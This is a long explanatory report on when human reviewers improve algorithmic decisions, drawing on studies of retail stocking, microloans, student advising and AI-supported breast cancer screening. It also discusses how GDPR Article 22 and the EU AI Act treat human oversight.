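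A new part has no sales history for forecasting demand, but the merchants could learn about demand from suppliers. While a car is under warranty, its owner usually gets parts through a dealer, who buys them from manufacturers such as Bosch, so manufacturers see which parts are selling before an independent retailer does. The researchers learned in interviews that merchants and suppliers exchange this information all the time. For an older part, the retailer's own records probably contain most of what a merchant could find out.

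This is private information, meaning something relevant that the reviewer knows but that is missing from the algorithm's data. If new products earn a tenth of the company's profit, overrides on them would add about 2.3% to total profit, so overrides on older products must have reduced it by about 8%. A company could avoid that loss with a different kind of limit, allowing overrides only on new products, which it can identify in advance.

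People can also supply information the algorithm lacks without overriding its final decision. The *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection*, an overview of research in the journal *Management Science*, describes a later experiment by Kesavan and colleagues at an American car-parts chain. People adjusted the forecasts that went into the stocking algorithm, and profits rose by 4.92% on average. The benefit was greatest for products with high margins, short sales histories or large suppliers.

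This arrangement lets merchants report what they have heard about demand and leaves the stock calculation to the algorithm. That may be why their judgment helped overall this time, although the two experiments also involved different decisions. *Algorithmic Decision-Making Safeguarded by Human Knowledge* (2022) describes a similar proposal for predicting how long surgery will take, in which the algorithm uses a person's adjustment as one of its inputs.

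### Loan evaluators who saw the algorithm's reasons

Reviewers may not always need private information about a case to improve on an algorithm. In two studies of small consumer loans, people improved on one by studying its reasons.

Lu and Zhang (2025) ran the field experiment in *1 + 1 > 2?* with a large microloan company. They varied how much information evaluators received, whether they worked with the AI, and whether they saw an explanation of its decisions. The smaller set of information had 12 items, including income and home ownership. The larger set added about 60 more, such as online shopping, spending on games, and visits to malls and hospitals. W. P. Carey News' *Better together* (2025) gives the main results:

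| Who evaluated the applications | Information | Loans in default |
|---|---|---|
| The company before it introduced AI | Not stated | 12.8% |
| People alone | About 70 items | 10.6% |
| AI alone | About 70 items | 5.2% |
| People with the AI and its explanations | About 70 items | 3.1% |

The last arrangement prevented about 21 more defaults per 1,000 loans than the AI alone. Evaluators improved on the AI only when they had both the larger set of information and the explanations. Lu and Zhang conclude that the combination made people think again. The evaluators connected details the AI had highlighted with others it had overlooked, and some of those connections corrected its mistakes.

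The evaluators also reduced a gender gap. The AI treated online gaming as an important sign of creditworthiness, which favoured men because they were more likely to play. Evaluators who saw this explanation could question whether gaming was relevant to a particular borrower's creditworthiness. However, borrowers lost some privacy, since a stranger could read about their shopping and hospital trips.

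A lower default rate does not prove that the decisions were better for applicants, because a lender can also reduce defaults by turning more people away. *The Power of Disagreement* (2025), a related field experiment by Wang, Zhang and Lu, addresses this problem. In an ASU News interview, *Keeping tabs on the algorithm*, Lu says that evaluators rejected fewer qualified borrowers without approving significantly more risky ones. Overall approval standards did not change.

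The experiment gave people either limited or rich information, with or without the algorithm's reasons. *The Power of Disagreement* reports that people working with the algorithm outperformed both people alone and the algorithm alone in all four conditions. Lu and Zhang, by contrast, found that people needed both rich information and explanations to improve on the AI. But both studies found that explanations helped evaluators correct the AI's mistakes.

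Seeing the algorithm's reasons did not make evaluators disagree with it much more often, but their disagreements were more likely to improve the decision. Evaluators were better at telling when to override if they noticed recommendations that seemed to conflict with the reasons given, such as a loan refusal that listed a steady income and a clean repayment record among its main factors. Disagreeing too often made decisions worse, and judging applicants differently from the algorithm did not by itself improve them.

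A visible contradiction can point to a mistake even when the reviewer has no extra information about the applicant. The Zurich forecasters had no such contradiction to look for.

Explanations can also help people use private information. In three demand-forecasting experiments by Balakrishnan and colleagues, described in the *Management Science* overview, people who knew which inputs the algorithm used were better at judging when to depart from its forecast. For instance, a shop manager who learns that a forecast already includes the weather has no reason to lower it further because of rain.

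### Loan officers who interview borrowers

Small-business lending gives reviewers more chance to learn something new. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) studied a Chinese lender that had relied on human experts until 2020 and on AI alone from 2021. The lender brought loan officers back in mid-2023. A new cap on interest rates had stopped the AI from offsetting high risks by charging more, and the company was seeking new clients whose prospects were harder to judge from data.

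The AI recommends whether to lend, how much, at what rate and for how long. An officer then talks to the applicant online for about 30 minutes and makes the final decision. The researchers compared the profit on loans that officers had approved in 2024 with an estimate of what the AI's recommended terms would have earned.

The officers added to profit on average, but their contribution varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 6% of the amount borrowed. They added more when their notes covered matters such as the business's prospects, support from the owner's family or the reason for a lawsuit. They added less when they came from the same hometown as the borrower, had approved fewer loans than their colleagues, or worked at peak hours.

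The benefit of the extra information was modest. Each measure of that information was associated with an improvement of 0.2 to 0.5 percentage points of the amount borrowed, while some signs of fatigue or distrust of the algorithm were associated with losses of more than one point. These are correlations, and the comparison covers only approved loans, so it leaves out profit that officers gave up by refusing good applicants.

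Even so, a strict limit on overrides could keep such officers from using what they learn. Chen and colleagues describe an experiment by Costello and others on trade credit, which lets business customers pay for goods later. Lenders with more freedom to depart from an automated recommendation reduced credit risk more than lenders with less. The difference was largest for private companies without social media accounts, about which an algorithm would presumably have less information.

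Lending staff may not always have this advantage. *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025) found in a randomised experiment that car loans decided by an algorithm earned 10.2% more profit and had 6.8% fewer defaults than those decided by human underwriters. The experiment compared the two separately, so it did not test human review, but it suggests that a lender should check what its staff know before giving them wide discretion.

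### Advisers at Georgia State University

Georgia State University uses an algorithm to warn advisers about students who may be in trouble. According to The EDU Ledger's *The Algorithm in the Advising Office*, the system produces more than 100,000 alerts a year. Each goes to the student's adviser, who decides whether to call, arrange a meeting, or send a text or routine email. Advisers can depart from the algorithm as often as they like, because an alert only directs their attention to a student.

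A large trial tested a more intensive version of this advising at Georgia State and ten other American universities. Starting in 2016, more than 5,000 low-income or first-generation students received extra help from dedicated advisers, and a similar number received the usual advice. The extra help included regular degree planning and responses to alerts. Most of the dedicated advisers had 150 students or fewer, far below the usual caseload.

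Ithaka S+R's *MAAPS Advising Experiment* reports that 70% of students in each group had graduated after six years. At Georgia State, however, the graduation rate was seven percentage points higher among students who got the extra help. This may be because Georgia State ran the programme for all six years, while the other universities stopped after three and often had trouble putting it into practice. The difference could also be due to chance, since Ithaka S+R tested 11 universities separately at a 10% significance threshold. But the helped students there had also earned better grades and more credits by the end of their fourth year.

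The trial cannot show how much of this improvement came from advisers' knowledge, because the students received more attention of every kind. In *Discretion in the Loop*, Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues (2025) tried to find out from the records of the programme's five advisers at Georgia State.

The researchers paired students who had nearly identical school grades, family finances and other details at enrollment, then created artificial datasets by randomly swapping the recorded advice within pairs. If the advice reflected only those details and had no effect of its own, swapping it should not systematically weaken its connection with the students' later results. If the connection is stronger in the real records than in the artificial ones, the advisers may have known something else about the students, or their advice may have affected the results.

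Five of the 20 kinds of advice passed this test for either high grades or staying enrolled. They made up 5,615 of the 8,385 pieces of advice in the analysis, so Schechtman and colleagues describe two-thirds of the advice as "plausibly" expertly targeted. They also prove that this kind of data alone cannot establish expertise.

The connections have other explanations. Three of the five kinds of advice were associated with worse results, perhaps because advisers gave them to students who were already struggling. Students who asked about next term's timetable probably planned to return anyway. The matching used details from enrolment, so an adviser who reacted to a poor grade last term could pass the test, even though that grade would not be private information because the university's current risk scores include grades.

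The notes are better evidence that the advisers knew things the algorithm did not. One adviser planned a timetable with classrooms close together for a student whose health made long walks difficult. Another student had no permanent home and was staying with friends and family. Advisers learn such facts in conversation, which takes time, and that may be one reason the programme did better at a university that kept caseloads low. Other notes mention missed appointments, which a university could add to the algorithm's data.

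The trial therefore supports the view that advisers had useful private information, but it does not establish that this information raised the graduation rate.

### How far to intervene and what to learn from it

A limit on the number of overrides still allows large ones. If an algorithm proposes ten bottles of juice and the worker cuts this to four, the new figure is closer to demand only when customers want fewer than seven. In general, a change reduces the error only if it is in the right direction and less than twice the size of the original error. A reviewer who has good reason to go lower, but little idea how much lower, should therefore make a small change.

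Limiting the size of overrides protects against overcorrection, as it did when forecasters could move an algorithm's estimates of test scores by only a few percentiles. A retailer could also limit both number and size, for example by letting workers reduce two products per machine by up to 30% each and requiring a stated reason for anything larger. The right limits would depend on how often workers know something useful, and the company would have to find them by testing.

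Feedback might help reviewers judge when to intervene, but the evidence is indirect. In an online experiment by Dargnies and colleagues, described in the *Management Science* overview, the share of managers who delegated hiring to an algorithm rose from 34% to 50% when they learned how well they had chosen workers. This suggests that feedback can reduce overconfidence, but it doesn't show that feedback would make managers better at choosing which of the algorithm's decisions to change.

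In July 2024, the Chinese small-business lender began to judge officers on the quality of their loans, including recent defaults, as well as the number. Afterwards, the information that officers gathered added more to profit, and personal ties did less damage, but fatigue and distrust of the algorithm did more. Being accountable for bad loans may have made officers more eager to trust their own judgment when they should have followed the recommendation.

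Lenders, like bail judges, get incomplete feedback from ordinary experience, because they never learn whether a rejected applicant would have repaid.

### How staff and customers react

The effects on inventory and sales do not show whether vending workers resented the two-product limit. Some may have welcomed having fewer decisions to make, and others may have felt the company no longer trusted them. The forecasters in the experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues were equally satisfied whether or not their adjustments had a limit, but they were in a short study and did not work under the rule every day.

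An experiment with sales staff at a multinational pharmaceutical company shows that such reactions can affect performance. Krakowski and colleagues varied how staff worked with an AI system, including their authority to make decisions, their training and their incentives. Sales performance improved when the arrangement suited the way staff preferred to think. When it did not, performance could fall below its original level, and interviews and other qualitative evidence suggested that staff were confused about their roles and were not using the system. A company that limits overrides should therefore check whether workers still use them or have stopped looking for mistakes.

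Customers may value a reviewer who adds no private information. In *My Advisor, Her AI, and Me*, another field experiment, human involvement made people more willing to follow AI-based investment advice, especially on riskier investments. The advice itself was no better or worse. Customers trusted it more because of how they felt about the human adviser, and they benefited because they acted on it.

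## Radiologists in AI-supported breast screening

When overrides are limited, the reviewer chooses which outputs need human judgment. In some breast screening programmes, software instead estimates the risk in each image, and the riskiest images go to more radiologists.

Screening programmes invite women without symptoms for regular mammograms, which are X-rays of the breast. In much of Europe, two radiologists read each mammogram independently. If they disagree, another reader or a consensus meeting decides whether to recall the woman for more tests. Double reading finds more cancers than single reading but takes about twice the work. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (2025), a study of the German programme, describes a shortage of radiologists, who interpret hundreds of images a week, most with no sign of cancer.

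### One radiologist or two

The Swedish MASAI trial tested whether an AI risk score could show which mammograms need a second radiologist. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report the full results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*, published in *The Lancet*. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported reading or to standard reading by two radiologists without AI.

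The software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. Sossavi, Roy and Molière (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, set out what happened next:

| AI risk score | Radiologists who read the image | AI marks on suspicious areas |
|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | One | Hidden |
| 8–9 | One | Shown |
| 10 | Two | Shown |

About 90% of the mammograms in the AI group each went to a single radiologist, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. If a woman's score was in the top 1%, the radiologist recalled her unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. The AI never cleared an image alone, so its role was advisory for every woman.

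### More cancers found with fewer readings

The trial's main measure was the number of interval cancers. These are cancers that screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next screening, or within two years of the last one. They tend to be more aggressive than cancers found at screening.

| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
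| Cancers found at screening | about 338 | about 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of cancers found at screening (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer who were cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

The group sizes come from The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, the interval cancers from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, and the readings from ScienceBlog's *AI catches more breast cancers and cuts radiologist workload by nearly half*. The numbers of cancers found at screening were calculated from the sensitivity and the number of interval cancers. For example, 338 is 80.5% of the 420 cancers in the AI group.

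The difference in sensitivity is statistically significant (*p* = 0.031). The AI group had 12% fewer interval cancers per woman, with a plausible range from 35% fewer to 18% more, so chance could explain this difference (*p* = 0.41). Before the trial, the researchers had decided to accept AI-supported reading if they could rule out an increase of 20% or more, and the upper end of the range, 18%, is just below that limit.

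False alarms did not increase. In each group, radiologists recalled about 1.5% of the women who did not have cancer, or roughly 800 women.

In the interim analysis of the first 80,033 women, reading workload was 44.3% lower in the AI group than in the standard group. The difference in the table is almost the same, with radiologists making about 1.2 readings per woman in the AI group and 2.1 in the standard group.

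The rise in sensitivity may overstate the benefit to women. Random assignment should give both groups about the same number of women with cancer, but screening found about 76 more cancers in the AI group, which had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Most of the other 65 or so would presumably have shown up at a later screening or never caused any trouble. Somewhat reassuringly, sensitivity rose for invasive cancers but not for in-situ ones, which have not spread into the surrounding tissue. The AI group also had fewer large interval cancers (38 against 48), although the researchers did not test this difference. None of these results show whether fewer women died.

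### What the second radiologist adds

The trial supports giving less human review to low-risk cases. A second reading helps only if it finds something the first one missed, and that seldom happens in groups where cancer is very rare.

Let *p* be the share of women in a group who have cancer, and *m* the share of those cancers that only a second radiologist would find. The programme needs 1/(*p* × *m*) second readings to find one more cancer. If *m* is 10%, that is 200 second readings in a high-risk group where 5% of women have cancer, and 20,000 in a low-risk group where 0.05% do.

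The calculation depends on a score that separates the two groups well. A cancer with a low score gets the least human attention, and the radiologist reads the image without marks to help. Radiologists who know the score is low may also look less carefully, which would be automation bias.

The AI group in the trial had fewer second readings and also had AI marks on suspicious images. Having fewer second readings may have caused radiologists to miss a few cancers while the marks helped them find many more. The results show that the two changes combined worked, but not that the second readings were useless.

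The results also don't show what the remaining radiologist contributed. At least one radiologist read every image in the AI group, so there was no group in which the AI decided alone. The radiologists may have caught cancers that the AI had scored as low-risk, or they may mainly have prevented false alarms.

### AI alone and AI with a radiologist

Another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD (Dembrower and colleagues, 2023), compared these arrangements directly. Sossavi and colleagues include its results in their 2026 review. Two radiologists and an AI system each assessed the mammograms of 55,581 women, so the researchers could work out what different combinations of readers would have found.

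| Who reads the image | Cancers found per 1,000 women | Women recalled |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 4.43 | 1.55% |
| AI and one radiologist | 4.70 | 2.80% |
| AI and two radiologists | 4.84 | 3.10% |
| Two radiologists | 4.50 | 2.93% |

AI alone found nearly as many cancers as two radiologists and recalled about half as many women. AI and one radiologist together found about 15 more cancers among the 55,581 women than AI alone, but recalled about 695 more women. That is about 46 extra recalls for each extra cancer, compared with an average of six or seven recalls per cancer when two radiologists read without AI. Many people would still accept 46 recalls to find one more cancer.

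The AI's low recall rate may be partly due to radiologists' judgment. When readers disagreed, the case went to a consensus meeting of radiologists, who could dismiss a false alarm. Without this review, an AI system might recall more women.

In *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (2026), de Vries, Lip and colleagues followed 10,889 women screened in and around Aberdeen. Two readers assessed each mammogram as usual, without seeing the AI's output. The AI flagged 1,345 women whom the readers had cleared, and human reviewers then looked at those images again.

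The reviewers recalled 55 of the 1,345 women, and 11 of those recalled had cancer. Routine reading had found 106 cancers, so the review raised the total by about 10%. Four of the 11 women had already been through arbitration, where people discussed their images but missed the cancer.

The reviewers rejected the other 1,290 flags, or 96%. Their most common reason was that the woman's previous mammogram looked much the same (54%), followed by signs that the marked area was benign (30%). At the setting used, the AI alone would have recalled 14.6% of women, compared with 4.5% under routine reading.

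Reviewing a flag took 30 seconds or less in nearly two-thirds of cases, and no longer than an ordinary reading in about 90%. At one minute each with a single reviewer, 1,345 reviews would take about 22 hours, or two hours for each extra cancer found. The study used two or three reviewers per case, which would multiply that time.

The three-year follow-up is unfinished, so the number of cancers the reviewers wrongly dismissed is not yet known. De Vries and colleagues also tested only one AI system in one region, and the system could not read roughly a tenth of the mammograms it received.

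The radiologists contributed differently in the two studies, largely because the AI systems had different thresholds for flagging an image. The Swedish system recalled few women, so a radiologist mainly caught cancers it had missed, while the Aberdeen system flagged many women, so reviewers mainly removed false alarms. The value of human review therefore depends on this threshold as well as on the reviewer's skill.

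### A larger test on past mammograms

Google's mammography system did better than a human reader at finding cancer in a study of 115,973 British women. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, several of them at Google, ran the system on mammograms from 2015 and 2016 and checked which women were diagnosed with cancer within 39 months (*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, 2026).

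The AI alone flagged 54.1% of those cancers, compared with 43.7% for the first human reader. These shares are much lower than the Swedish trial's because the total also includes cancers found at the next screening, three years later. The AI also flagged a larger share than the final consensus decision did. But it would have recalled 6.5% of women, compared with 5.5% for the first reader and 4.0% for the screening programme as a whole.

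Kelly and colleagues also simulated replacing the second human reader with the AI. This combination found 231 cancers that two human readers had missed, but it missed 40 that they had found. Detection was at least 17.7% higher than with two human readers. Total reading time fell by 32%, even though disagreements between the human and the AI raised the number of arbitration readings from 7,740 to 12,408.

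The AI alone found 9.33 cancers per 1,000 women, and the human and AI together found 10.2. This suggests that the human reader helped find more cancers. The gap is only a rough guide, because the two figures come from different calculations and a simulation cannot show how radiologists would behave when working with AI.

A later part of the study shows a risk of using the AI without human readers. The researchers ran it at 12 London sites without letting it influence care, using thresholds based on older images. At first it flagged 11.3% of women at one screening service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers flagged 3.8% and 5.3%. The researchers noticed the problem after about two weeks and raised the threshold. If the AI had been the only reader, hundreds of healthy women might have received alarming letters.

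A programme could prevent this by monitoring recall rates, without having anyone read every image. But recall rates give little information about missed cancers, which may take years to appear. Comparing the AI's output with a radiologist's reading can reveal some of them much sooner.

In *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues (2026) combined nine studies of AI reading mammograms alone. Average sensitivity was 73.3% and specificity was 92.4%. At that specificity, the AI would raise a false alarm for about 76 of every 1,000 women without cancer, compared with 15 in either group of the Swedish trial. Ciurescu and colleagues rate the certainty of these averages as very low because the studies set their thresholds in different ways. They conclude that the evidence supports using AI as a second reader and to sort images, but not to replace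 the radiologist.

### When nobody reads the low-risk images

A programme could also have radiologists read all images except those that the AI rates as lowest risk. Sossavi and colleagues describe a simulation by Dahlblom and colleagues with 14,772 screenings in Malmö. The AI cleared about half of the images alone, and two radiologists read the rest. Compared with double reading of all images, this would have missed about six of 127 cancers and avoided about 117 recalls. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (2026) describes a similar analysis of 30,724 Norwegian screenings, in which the AI could have cut human reading by about 70% while missing 2.7% of the cancers found at screening.

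Both analyses used past images, but a trial in Córdoba, Spain, tested the approach in practice. The AI cleared low-risk cases, and two radiologists read the others with AI support. Radiology Business' *Autonomous AI reduces radiologists' breast cancer screening workload in real-world setting* reports that workload fell by more than 60% and detection rose by over 15%, but recalls also rose by around 14%.

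The Córdoba result suggests that a programme can find more cancers overall even if radiologists stop reading low-risk images. Some cancers may still have been missed in the unread images, because AI support for the remaining images could have made up for them. To measure what a radiologist adds to low-risk images, a trial would have to send some of them to a radiologist and leave others to the AI, then count the interval cancers in each group.

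### What patients say they want

Most patients in recent surveys accept AI as long as a radiologist is involved. *Patient perceptions and attitudes towards the use of artificial intelligence in the symptomatic breast unit* reports the answers of 1,534 people who attended a clinic for breast symptoms between July and October 2024. Their symptoms may have made them more worried than women at a routine screening.

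Of these patients, 61% agreed to have a radiologist and an AI tool read their mammogram, while 67% objected to AI as the only reader. Even if AI proved more accurate, 66% would prefer a radiologist to review the images. Expected accuracy therefore cannot be the only reason they want a human reader, which fits the general surveys and hiring experiments. Few objected to AI in healthcare in general, with 46% calling it a good idea and 44% indifferent.

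An Italian survey of women in a screening programme found a similar pattern in 2021. *Patients' Perceptions and Attitudes to the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Breast Cancer Diagnosis* reports that 94% thought a radiologist should always interpret the mammogram, and 77% thought AI should serve at least as a second reader. Opinions varied with age and education. About half (52%) held software developers and radiologists jointly responsible for an AI system's mistakes. This may be another reason to want a radiologist involved, because when AI reads alone, no doctor has looked at the image and can answer for it.

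Most of the women of screening age interviewed for *Artificial intelligence and breast cancer screening in Serbia* (2026) thought that only radiologists should read mammograms, without AI assistance. The study contrasts this with surveys more favourable to AI, in which Norwegian participants preferred one radiologist and AI, and Dutch women wanted the radiologist to read first and the AI second.

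In a British survey described in the same study, women of screening age gave the most support to AI as a reading aid or as a replacement for one of the two readers. They gave the least to triage, in which AI sorts the images and decides how much human attention each one gets. Yet the Swedish trial tested triage and kept a radiologist for every image. Perhaps the women imagined a system that would dismiss some images without a radiologist reading them. They may also have disliked the idea that software could decide they needed less attention than somebody else.

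Few women refuse AI when a programme offers it alongside ordinary care. In the Aberdeen study, 93 of 17,421 women (0.5%) opted out. But participants still had two human readers, so the AI could only add a further check. The opt-out rate is therefore weak evidence of how many women would accept having one radiologist instead of two.

### Patients' wishes and the evidence

The evidence supports patients' preference for a radiologist working with AI fairly well. In the Swedish trial, radiologists working with AI found more cancers than two radiologists without it, and raised no more false alarms. ScreenTrustCAD suggests that a radiologist and AI together find a few more cancers than AI alone, and the Aberdeen reviewers spared many women an unnecessary recall.

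The case for the radiologist is weaker if patients want one regardless of accuracy. In some studies, AI alone already finds cancer as well as or better than a single human reader, and the software in the Swedish trial dates from 2021 and 2022. If a later system makes fewer mistakes alone than with a radiologist, the 66% who would still want a radiologist would be asking for a less accurate reading. They may have good reasons, such as wanting a doctor to take responsibility, but a public programme would have to weigh these against missed cancers and needless recalls.

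In the Swedish trial, the group screened without AI needed about 48,000 more readings than the group with AI, and screening found about 76 fewer cancers. Insisting on radiologists alone therefore takes time that they could spend examining women with symptoms.

Women may never notice which arrangement a programme has chosen. Lund University notes that the examination feels the same with or without AI, because AI changes only how the images are read. A programme that adopts the Swedish method could tell women that a radiologist still looks at every mammogram, which is what most of them ask for, and that the AI score determines whether a second radiologist also looks.

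## The right to human review in European law

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, restricts fully automated decisions and lets the people they affect ask for human review. Article 14 of the AI Act, the EU's law on AI systems, requires human oversight of certain systems whether or not the people affected want it.

### Article 22 and the right to ask for a person

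Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. The regulation's preamble gives two examples: the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruiting without human involvement. Article 22 doesn't cover automated song recommendations, because they don't affect anyone significantly.

Organisations can make such decisions only under an exception. *Human supervision and decision-support systems* (Barot, 2024), written for the French data protection regulator, lists three: the person has consented, the decision is necessary for a contract with them, or a law provides for it. Article 22 sets stricter conditions for decisions based on sensitive data, such as health records.

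When an organisation relies on consent or a contract, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. When it relies on a law, that law must contain suitable safeguards.

Article 22 of the GDPR applies only to solely automated decisions, which gives organisations a reason to add a token reviewer. A bank, for example, might try to avoid the article by having an employee click "confirm" on every refusal.

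In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and supplies the scores to lenders. A person who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA how it had arrived at the score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that the lender made the decision. Under that interpretation, the applicant would have had little protection, because SCHUFA would have made no decision and the lender would not have known how SCHUFA calculated the score.

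The Court also treated Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if the person never objects. An organisation must therefore qualify for an exception before it automates a decision, and the right to ask for human review is an additional safeguard.

Barot reads the ruling as finding that bank employees' involvement was not meaningful because they always followed the score. This goes a little further than the ruling, which was about the agency's score and set no standard for how carefully an employee must check it. The court also did not decide how heavily a lender must rely on a score before the score counts as the decision.

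### Article 14 and oversight by default

The AI Act treats a system as high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products or has a purpose listed in Annex III. The list includes assessing creditworthiness, selecting job applicants and deciding university admissions.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the company that develops a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to appoint overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

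In general, the Act does not require a person to approve every output. A lender could use a supervisory arrangement, in which its software decides and staff watch and step in. But when a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical traits, two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

| | Article 22 of the GDPR | Article 14 of the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
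| What it covers | Solely automated decisions with significant effects | High-risk AI systems, even if a person makes the final decision |
| Who starts the review | The decision subject | The organisation, without a request |
| Does a person look at each case? | Only if the decision subject asks | Not necessarily |
| Status in December 2026 | In force | Not yet applicable |

### What is in force in December 2026

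Article 14 was due to apply to Annex III systems from August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed this to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products, the date is now 2 August 2028. One reason for the delay was that the technical standards for high-risk systems were late, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). The standards bodies had missed two deadlines and by October had published only one standard, on quality management. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are excessive and that the amendment mainly delayed them.

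In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22, which has not changed since it began to apply in May 2018. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains that the new version would set out when automated decisions are permitted instead of giving people a right not to be subject to them. It would also let a company automate a decision needed for a contract even if a person could have made it. Under the current wording, a rejected borrower can argue that automation was not "necessary" because the bank had staff who could have decided.

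EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, warns that automated decisions could become the default in areas such as employment and credit, with human intervention reduced to a formality. In February, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together national data protection authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) called for the changes to be clarified (EDPB and EDPS, 2026). According to Cuatrecasas' *EDPB and EDPS publish Joint Opinion on the Digital Omnibus Proposal*, the two bodies want to keep the prohibition in principle.

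Member states seem to have had doubts too. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reports that an early compromise text in the Council of the EU, which represents their governments, dropped the change to Article 22. The Council announced its final negotiating position in October in *Digital rulebook* (2026). Parliament had not yet agreed on its own position, according to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, so talks on the final text could not begin. In mid-November, *Digitaler Omnibus*, a topic page on the German news site netzpolitik.org, still described the GDPR changes as planned.

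### Authority, competence, time and information

Neither article sets a minimum time for a review or a minimum share of decisions that reviewers must overturn. The EDPS paper on human oversight describes the conditions a reviewer needs in practice, but it does not interpret the law.

A reviewer needs the authority to change a decision, but formal authority may not be enough. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three groups that received different levels of support. Advisers could change the classification, but some local managers discouraged or prohibited this because they feared scrutiny from their superiors. The advisers also had too much work and too little training.

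To be competent, a reviewer must understand both the subject and the system, such as lending and the weaknesses of the credit-scoring software. The EDPS recommends showing reviewers examples of the system's failures during training, since this can reduce automation bias.

The time a reviewer needs depends on the question. A reviewer can confirm in moments that a photograph shows a person driving, but needs longer to judge whether the driver is breaking the law. Social media moderators often have only seconds to judge whether flagged content is harmful.

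Reviewers also need information about the case and the reasons for the output, but explanations can mislead them. The paper describes an experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for invented patients. They chose less accurately when a wrong recommendation came with a limited but easily understood explanation.

Even a reviewer who meets all four conditions might not use their position to protect the person the decision is about. The EDPS adds a further condition, "fitting intentions", meaning that the reviewer is trying to prevent harm. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax records and issued debt notices. Staff had the power to stop wrong notices, but many processed them without proper review because management rewarded volume over accuracy.

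A study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre suggests that this could also happen in lending. It included experiments with 1,400 professionals in lending and human resources. Some received recommendations from an AI system designed to reduce bias, and others from a system that was not. The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put their employer's interests before fairness.

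### An invented loan refusal

Suppose Ana applies online for a €6,000 loan. The bank's software recommends refusing it because her credit record lists an unpaid phone bill that belongs to another woman with the same name. A loan officer confirms the refusal, and the bank tells Ana that a person reviewed her application.

| What the officer needs | What the bank provides | What would give Ana a real review |
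|---|---|---|
| Authority | A manager must approve any reversal, but not a refusal | The officer can approve a loan of this size alone |
| Competence | An hour's training on how to use the screen | Experience in lending and practice with wrong scores |
| Time | 120 refusals to check in an eight-hour day, or four minutes each | Enough time to call Ana and check the bill |
| Information | A score and a red light | The credit record and the main reasons for the score |

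The bank's arrangement fails on all four counts. The officer sees only a score and a red light, so more time alone would not reveal that the problem is a phone bill. If the officer had the full record but still only four minutes, they might notice the bill without having time to find out whose it is.

Ana could argue that the refusal was solely automated despite the officer's click. If a credit agency supplied the score, the SCHUFA ruling would support her. The bank would then need one of the exceptions. If it relied on her consent or the contract exception, she could ask for human intervention, but that would help her little if the same officer looked at the same red light again.

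As with approval prompts, a very low reversal rate would not prove that the review was a formality. An external audit found that Spanish police followed 95% of the recommendations made by VioGén, an algorithm that assesses the risk of domestic violence. The EDPS says this could reflect trust in the tool, although it also raises doubts about how independently the officers judged cases. A bank could learn more by planting known errors, as Anthropic did with its testers and airport security does with images of fake threats in luggage X-rays.

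Better conditions would not guarantee a correct decision either, since most of the bail judges had full authority and still made worse choices than an algorithm. Ana's case, though, contains a specific mistake that a reviewer could find.

### Who asks for review

People who contest a decision want more than a second look at the same data. The property owners in the holiday-rental interviews wanted someone who could consider their circumstances. Earlier research found that rejected borrowers cared more about the type and speed of a review than about who carried it out. Ana, for example, would probably prefer a phone call this week to a review by a senior manager next month.

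The hiring experiment with American job seekers allows a rough comparison of the two legal designs. Applicants valued the right to have a person re-examine a rejection, but they valued having a person decide from the start nearly twice as much. Article 14 does not guarantee an initial human decision either, because it allows forms of supervision in which nobody looks at most cases.

People might not choose a human decision-maker if it costs them more. In an experiment reported in the law article *Worse Than Human?* (2022), people often preferred an algorithm to decide, especially when it offered them some benefit. Costs and benefits affected their choice more than relative accuracy did. People also tended to stay with the decision-maker they were initially assigned. If a bank makes automated decisions the default and human review slow or expensive, a low number of review requests may only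 mean that customers stayed with the default.

Others may want review but be unable to ask for it. *Contestability on the Margins* examines how people from marginalised communities in the United States and India experience applying for public services and appealing decisions. People needed an explanation of a refusal to contest it, but an explanation was not enough, because some were afraid to object or did not know enough about the law. An immigrant who fears trouble with the authorities may not appeal even when a refusal is plainly mistaken.

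### What the job is like for overseers

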